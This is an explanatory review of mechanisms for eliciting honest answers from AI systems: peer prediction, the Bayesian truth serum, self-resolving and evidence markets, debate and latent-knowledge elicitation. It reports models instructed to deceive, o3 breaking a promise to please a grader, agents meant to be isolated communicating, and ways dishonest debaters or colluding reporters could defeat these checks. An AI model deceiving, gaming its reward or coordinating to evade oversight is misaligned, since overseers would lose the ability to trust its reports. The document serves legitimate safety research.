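Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answers and honest predictions form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The proof uses the fact that distorting an answer can't increase the information it carries about another participant's answer. As with earlier methods, a lie that only relabels the answers can still score as well as honesty. A second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ,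 as long as there are enough models and experts from the same population. Both results concern a model that lies while its peers are honest.

For the training test, the researchers damaged Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it by training it to prefer the high-scoring answer over the low-scoring one in 120,000 pairs. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the result. Training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking a judge model to grade the answers, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

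The answers in those pairs came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers had told only one of them to deceive. The score therefore mainly had to distinguish the deceptive copy from the other three, and the damaged model could then learn from the honest copies. This is an achievement for such a weak expert, but it is easier than training a group in which nobody knows how many models are lying.

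Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. A judge did worse than chance against deceptive models five to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Resistance to deception grew with the size gap. They argue that a weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and lowers the source's score more than it would with a strong expert, which can work out the answer itself. The pattern also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

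The appendix results are less regular and depend on the choice of expert as well as the size gap. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest version of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive version on 80% of questions. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen expert did equally well on models less than a quarter of its size, the reverse of the expected pattern. When a three-billion-parameter Qwen expert was used on a seven-billion-parameter model, the honest version scored higher only 44% of the time.

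The scores were much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.24 for a judge of the larger size. These correlations are low partly because a graded score can't correlate perfectly with a right-or-wrong label. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, but it was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

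### When the liars are in the majority

If the scores mainly reward resemblance to the group, they should fail when most of the group is deceptive. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, telling one, two or three of them to deceive. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them.

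A 0.36-billion-parameter expert performed better. It still scored the honest models higher when the group was evenly split between honest and deceptive models, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The researchers also calculated what each model would have scored if it alone had switched between honesty and deception. With this expert, honesty earned a higher score on average whatever the other models did, even when all of them were deceptive.

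Each of these models had instructions to write a convincing falsehood, but they had no way to agree on the same one, so they weren't colluding in the full sense. Four models that settled on a single false answer would predict each other very well. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

### Rewarding a model for resisting pressure

Language models often change a correct answer when a user disagrees with it, which is called sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reduce it with the Bayesian truth serum, Prelec's method of rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The group was 64 responses from one model, SmolLM3-3B, to the same true-or-false question, which came with a user's opinion. Each response contained an answer and a guess at how many people would say "true".

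Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions. After training, that fell to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These results were about as good as those of two methods that train on correct answers. But the test set had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group a sycophantic answer gets a lower average reward than an honest one, but they don't prove that training will end in honesty. If all 64 responses confidently give the same answer, they all get zero reward and the model stops learning. Two training runs ended in this uninformative equilibrium, one of them after the researchers removed the reward for accurate predictions. This reward can't detect systematic inversion either, so to avoid it Mytsyk and colleagues rely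 on the model mostly giving its real answers at the start of training.

### Why the results disagree

Two other studies of accuracy reached opposite conclusions. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), Baiting Chen of UCLA (not Yiling Chen), Zhu and colleagues had three seven-billion-parameter models label another model's answers as right or wrong. They scored the labels with a version of Yuqing Kong's method, which gives a score of zero to a model that always gives the same label, and adjusted each model's labelling probabilities without retraining it. The majority verdict was then 87% accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, against 78% for the best rival method, and 71% against 60% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. On the much harder GPQA it was 23% accurate, which was better than the rivals but below the 25% expected from random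 guessing among four options. Part of the improvement came from weak models catching up with a strong one. On ARC-Challenge the best of the three had scored 83% on its own, and the other two rose from under 60% to about 86%.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu (2026) had four language models judge 871 code-review items and found that every version of the truth serum was less accurate than a plain majority vote. The difference was small, about one percentage point, but statistically significant, and a smaller test on general questions showed the same pattern. The truth serum did reduce the calibration error of the group's stated confidence by 21 to 32%. Liu attributes the lower accuracy to three causes: the models share training data, which breaks conditional independence; they aren't strategic; and their stated confidences aren't coherent beliefs.

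The studies disagree partly because they used the scores for different things. Liu's models never received a reward or changed their behavior, so the truth serum was only a way of counting votes, and its incentives could have no effect. In the other experiments, the scores changed what the models said.

The kind of error probably matters more. A model instructed to lie is easy to spot because it invents claims that honest models are unlikely to make. Honest mistakes are harder to detect, because models that learned from similar data may all overlook the same bug, and comparing them then rewards the oversight. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, similarly conclude that when answers can't be checked, extra samples "merely reinforce shared misconceptions". Baiting Chen's team assumes conditional independence because its models run separately, but separate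 runs don't make errors independent, and two of the three models come from the Qwen family.

The sycophancy experiment avoids this difficulty because the peer responses only have to be good evidence of what the model believes. Responses from the same model meet that requirement even though they share all its misconceptions, so the reward can still discourage the model from deferring to the user. Accuracy rose because the model already knew most of the answers. When the model is wrong and the user is right, the same reward would teach the model to keep its wrong answer.

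## Can these methods oversee an AI that knows more than its judges?

In most experiments with language models, the researchers knew the right answers and could check whether a score had worked. Overseers of a more capable AI system may not be able to do this. Scalable oversight is the search for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. Amodei, Olah and colleagues introduced the term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), mainly for tasks where checking every result would take too much time or money. Each proposed method needs a substitute for known right answers.

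### Debate and latent knowledge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, who rewards the winner. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute until it depends on a point the judge can settle, so the method relies on human judgment of small steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value, the first traces the function step by step, and the argument ends with a question about which version of a library the company is running. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

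A dishonest debater can exploit a debate by splitting an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one, even if both know there is one. In the 2025 protocol, one AI, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover has hidden a flaw where neither AI can find it, the estimator can give many subclaims low probabilities, and the prover can't show which of those probabilities is wrong.

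Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. But some correct arguments also lose, because an honest prover needs a stable argument to win, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An argument that needs all of a hundred steps may be unstable. If the steps can fail independently, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. The original theorem used a wrong definition of stability, and three new co-authors found and fixed the error in a revision dated July 2026.

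Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The AI may know it is gone, but people can only reward answers that look right to them. Under such training, the AI could learn either to report what it knows or to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Either way, it would receive full reward on every question that people can judge correctly.

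The 2021 report leaves open what could replace the ground truth, and some later researchers have tried logical consistency. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) search a model's internal activity for a pattern that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, without using labels marking which statements are true. Researchers call methods of this type unsupervised elicitation.

### A market that settles itself

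Peer prediction uses other reporters as its stand-in, and in one of Chen's designs the peer who determines the payment knows more than the reporter. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for questions such as whether a policy worked. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moves the market from probability p to q earns

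r log(q / p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The last few forecasters, a number k that the operator fixes in advance, receive a flat fee instead.

A forecaster earns most by stating the probability she expects the last forecaster to give. If she is honest and later forecasters believe her, she expects that probability to equal her own, because if she expected new evidence to raise it, she should have raised hers already. But she can also influence the last forecast by lying. Suppose the market stands at 50% and her weak evidence puts her at 60%. Reporting 60% earns her 0.02 on average. She could instead report 90%, as though she had strong evidence. If the only forecaster after her has an independent observation that is right 75% of the time, that forecaster mostly defers to her, and the lie earns her 0.30 on average.

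Each additional observer reduces her influence. With five observers, lying earns her less than 0.01, and with very many it loses her 0.29. The operator therefore scores only forecasters followed by at least k others. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then a strict equilibrium if k is large enough. If everyone repeats the same forecast, everyone earns zero because nobody improves on the one before. Everyone swapping "yes" and "no" is still an equilibrium.

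The proof assumes that forecasters reason perfectly, start with the same beliefs, and have conditionally independent evidence, none of it too weak or too strong. Srinivasan and colleagues did not try the market on people, and they call empirical tests the most important next step.

The last forecaster's report can substitute for the outcome because she has learned what the earlier forecasters knew and has evidence of her own. A person overseeing an advanced AI system, by contrast, knows less than the system. Later forecasters can correct a lie only if they have independent evidence, and the number of forecasters needed rises steeply as that evidence weakens. If people were right 51% of the time on a hard question instead of 75%, the formula in the paper would require about 700 times as many of them. Other AI systems could replace people, but the method would then depend on those systems making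 independent errors.

### Bringing back a judge

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) describes a market with a less informed human judge. One model predicts what the judge will believe about a question at the end of a discussion, and this prediction serves as the market price. A second model earns a reward for showing the judge arguments that move the price. The process settles when the second model can't find an argument that would change the prediction.

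The person's final belief therefore has the same role as the last forecast in the self-resolving market. The person starts with less information than the models and gets some of their information through their arguments. If people find a false argument more convincing than any rebuttal, the price settles at the wrong value.

Chen's own recent work also brings back a judge. *Evidence Markets* (Safwan Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, June 2026), which Chen co-authored, proposes a market in which traders can submit evidence as well as bets. In the main example, traders bet on which language model is best at some task, and the evidence is test questions with answers. Once traders have submitted a set number of questions, the market calculates each model's share of correct answers and draws the winner at random, with higher-scoring models more likely to win. Traders earn money for useful questions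 even if they place no bet, and they earn most when the market is most uncertain.

The random draw limits what a trader can gain by withholding inconvenient questions, but it also makes the better model less likely to win. Suppose one trader holds a tenth of the evidence and the operator wants to guarantee that withholding it changes the winning probabilities by no more than 0.1 in total. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly would then beat one that answers 60% only 55% of the time. Safwan Hossain and colleagues point out that the operator can still look at the scores directly.

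Each question also has to be relevant, correct and new, and a language model judges whether it is. The paper rejects peer prediction for this job because that method's guarantees generally require peers with no outside stake, and here a peer may have bet on the result. Anyone who disagrees with a ruling can bid to challenge it by staking money, and the winning bidder submits a counter-argument. If the judge changes its ruling, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

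Safwan Hossain and colleagues concede that the judge remains a central point of failure but expect it to make fewer errors as models improve. That is plausible for test questions, but it doesn't help when the judge can't understand the evidence, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

### When peers share their mistakes

Replacing human peers with AI models weakens the assumption of independent errors. The extreme case for a surrogate scoring rule is a group of identical copies. Suppose the copies give the same answer to every question and say "yes" 60% of the time. One copy says "yes" 60% of the time, two copies both do so 60% of the time, and so do three. With these frequencies, the equations from the research funder's example give

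h + l = (0.60 − 0.60 × 0.60) / (0.60 − 0.60²) = 1

h × l = (0.60 × 0.60 − 0.60²) / (0.60 − 0.60²) = 0.

So h is 1 and l is 0, which means both estimated error rates are zero. The method treats the copies' answers as the ground truth and rewards reporters for matching the copies' mistakes.

Different models make many of the same errors. On the HELM benchmarks, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

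*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Elias Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the same problem in language models that judge which of two answers is better. The table gives its results on 400 pairs of answers with known labels. The "effective number" is how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as the group. Anyone can download the open-weight models, and the frontier models are among the most capable available.

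| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some questions are harder than others, which would produce shared errors in any group, so the researchers adjusted for how hard the open-weight models found each pair. They found that the correlation between frontier models hardly changed, and they did not identify its cause.

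Forecasting errors are even more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 events whose outcomes were known and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters. This figure overstates how much the models share mistaken beliefs, because two forecasters who both sensibly say 50% have the same error whichever way the event turns out.

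Overseers can reduce the problem by mixing strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 in a test by Elias Hossain and colleagues. As the table shows, this doubled the effective number of judges, but the three strongest models alone still produced a more accurate majority vote. The researchers also recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. Overseers would therefore still need some ground truth, because shared errors can't be measured from agreement alone. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defends voting across models when their errors are sufficiently independent, but it calls the chance that all of them give the same wrong answer an "irreducible error" that no measure of agreement can detect.

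### When peers coordinate

The guarantees also assume that reporters have no side information, such as an agreement to judge essays by their length. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. Copies of one model might not need to communicate, since each could settle on the same cue for the same reasons.

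In the self-resolving market, the last k forecasters earn a flat fee whatever they report, so an AI system that controlled them could set everyone else's payments without losing any money. Closing the market at random makes those places harder to target. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest giving them to trusted forecasters, if the operator has any. For overseers of advanced AI, these would probably be people or weaker models, which again know less than the system they are checking. Another option in the paper is to run two markets isolated from each other and score each against the other, which helps against collusion only if they stay isolated.

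Debate is less vulnerable to collusion than most peer prediction methods, whose payments let two reporters both gain by agreeing on a false answer. In debate, one debater's reward is the other's loss, so they can't both gain this way.

### When training takes the place of payment

The theorems about truthful equilibria apply to a trained model only if it aims to maximise its reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this aim in versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents that described a grader who rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences.

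The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if they said it rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend towards the grader's preferences in coding style, though its strength varied between tests.

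These results make it more realistic to assume that some AI systems maximise their payment, but they also show the danger of relying on that assumption. If such a system detects that its peers share a mistake, a peer prediction score rewards it for repeating the mistake. If it infers that nobody is grading its answers, the theorems no longer imply that it will be honest.

A model may also have aims of its own that a false report would serve. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) prove that peer scores can outweigh such aims under strong conditions. Each AI reports its "type", which covers its abilities, preferences and beliefs. The designer knows what each type believes about the others, so every report implies a forecast of the other reports. A quadratic score like Brier's measures how well that forecast fits, and the designer scales up the score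 until the expected loss from any lie outweighs what the AI could gain by it.

In their example, one type believes there is a two-thirds chance that its peer is of the "high" type, and the other type is certain of it. Lying about one's type therefore lowers the expected score by 2/9. If an AI could gain a benefit of 1 from lying, the designer would have to multiply the score by at least 4.5. If the two types instead put the chance at 50% and 51%, the multiplier would have to be at least 5,000.

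Bergemann and colleagues argue that large rewards need not cost money when the reporters are AI systems. A condition that is harder to meet is that the designer must already know what every possible type of AI believes about the others. They present their result as a theoretical benchmark. Qiu and colleagues avoid the need for this prior knowledge by using an expert model's predictions.

### Whose beliefs does the model report?

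When errors are independent, a surrogate scoring rule needs only one outside fact to distinguish honest answers from flipped ones: whether "yes" or "no" is more often the true answer. Nobody has found a comparable fact that distinguishes what an AI system believes from what people would believe. Suppose that in a set of statements, 60% are true and people would accept 58%. Knowing that most of the statements are true rules out flipped answers, but it doesn't distinguish an AI that reports its own beliefs from one that predicts human opinion. Either AI could also give consistent answers that agree well with its peers' answers.

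Unsupervised elicitation faces the same ambiguity. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found none reliable. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers also asked whether comments collected by the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct, and almost every method followed a comment's political leaning more closely than its accuracy. They suggest that the methods pick out whichever feature is most prominent in the model. In a real application, that feature could be what humans believe.

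Some methods find a scale that separates true statements from false ones but don't show which end means "true", so the researchers used the correct labels to decide. This helped the methods by supplying the kind of outside fact that a surrogate scoring rule needs, but they still often found the wrong feature.

Some evidence also suggests that models inherit human patterns of error. Spiro found that the three models overestimated the chance of an event on much the same subjects as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. But the comparison covers only five subject categories, too few to establish the pattern.

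Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many separate predictors, and supplementing the unsupervised training with easy questions whose answers were known. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably. They did not test models that deliberately resist elicitation, or methods that retrain the whole model. They warn that failures could go unnoticed, because overseers would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with. Easy questions can't fully solve this problem, since on most of them an honest AI and one that predicts human beliefs would give the same answer.
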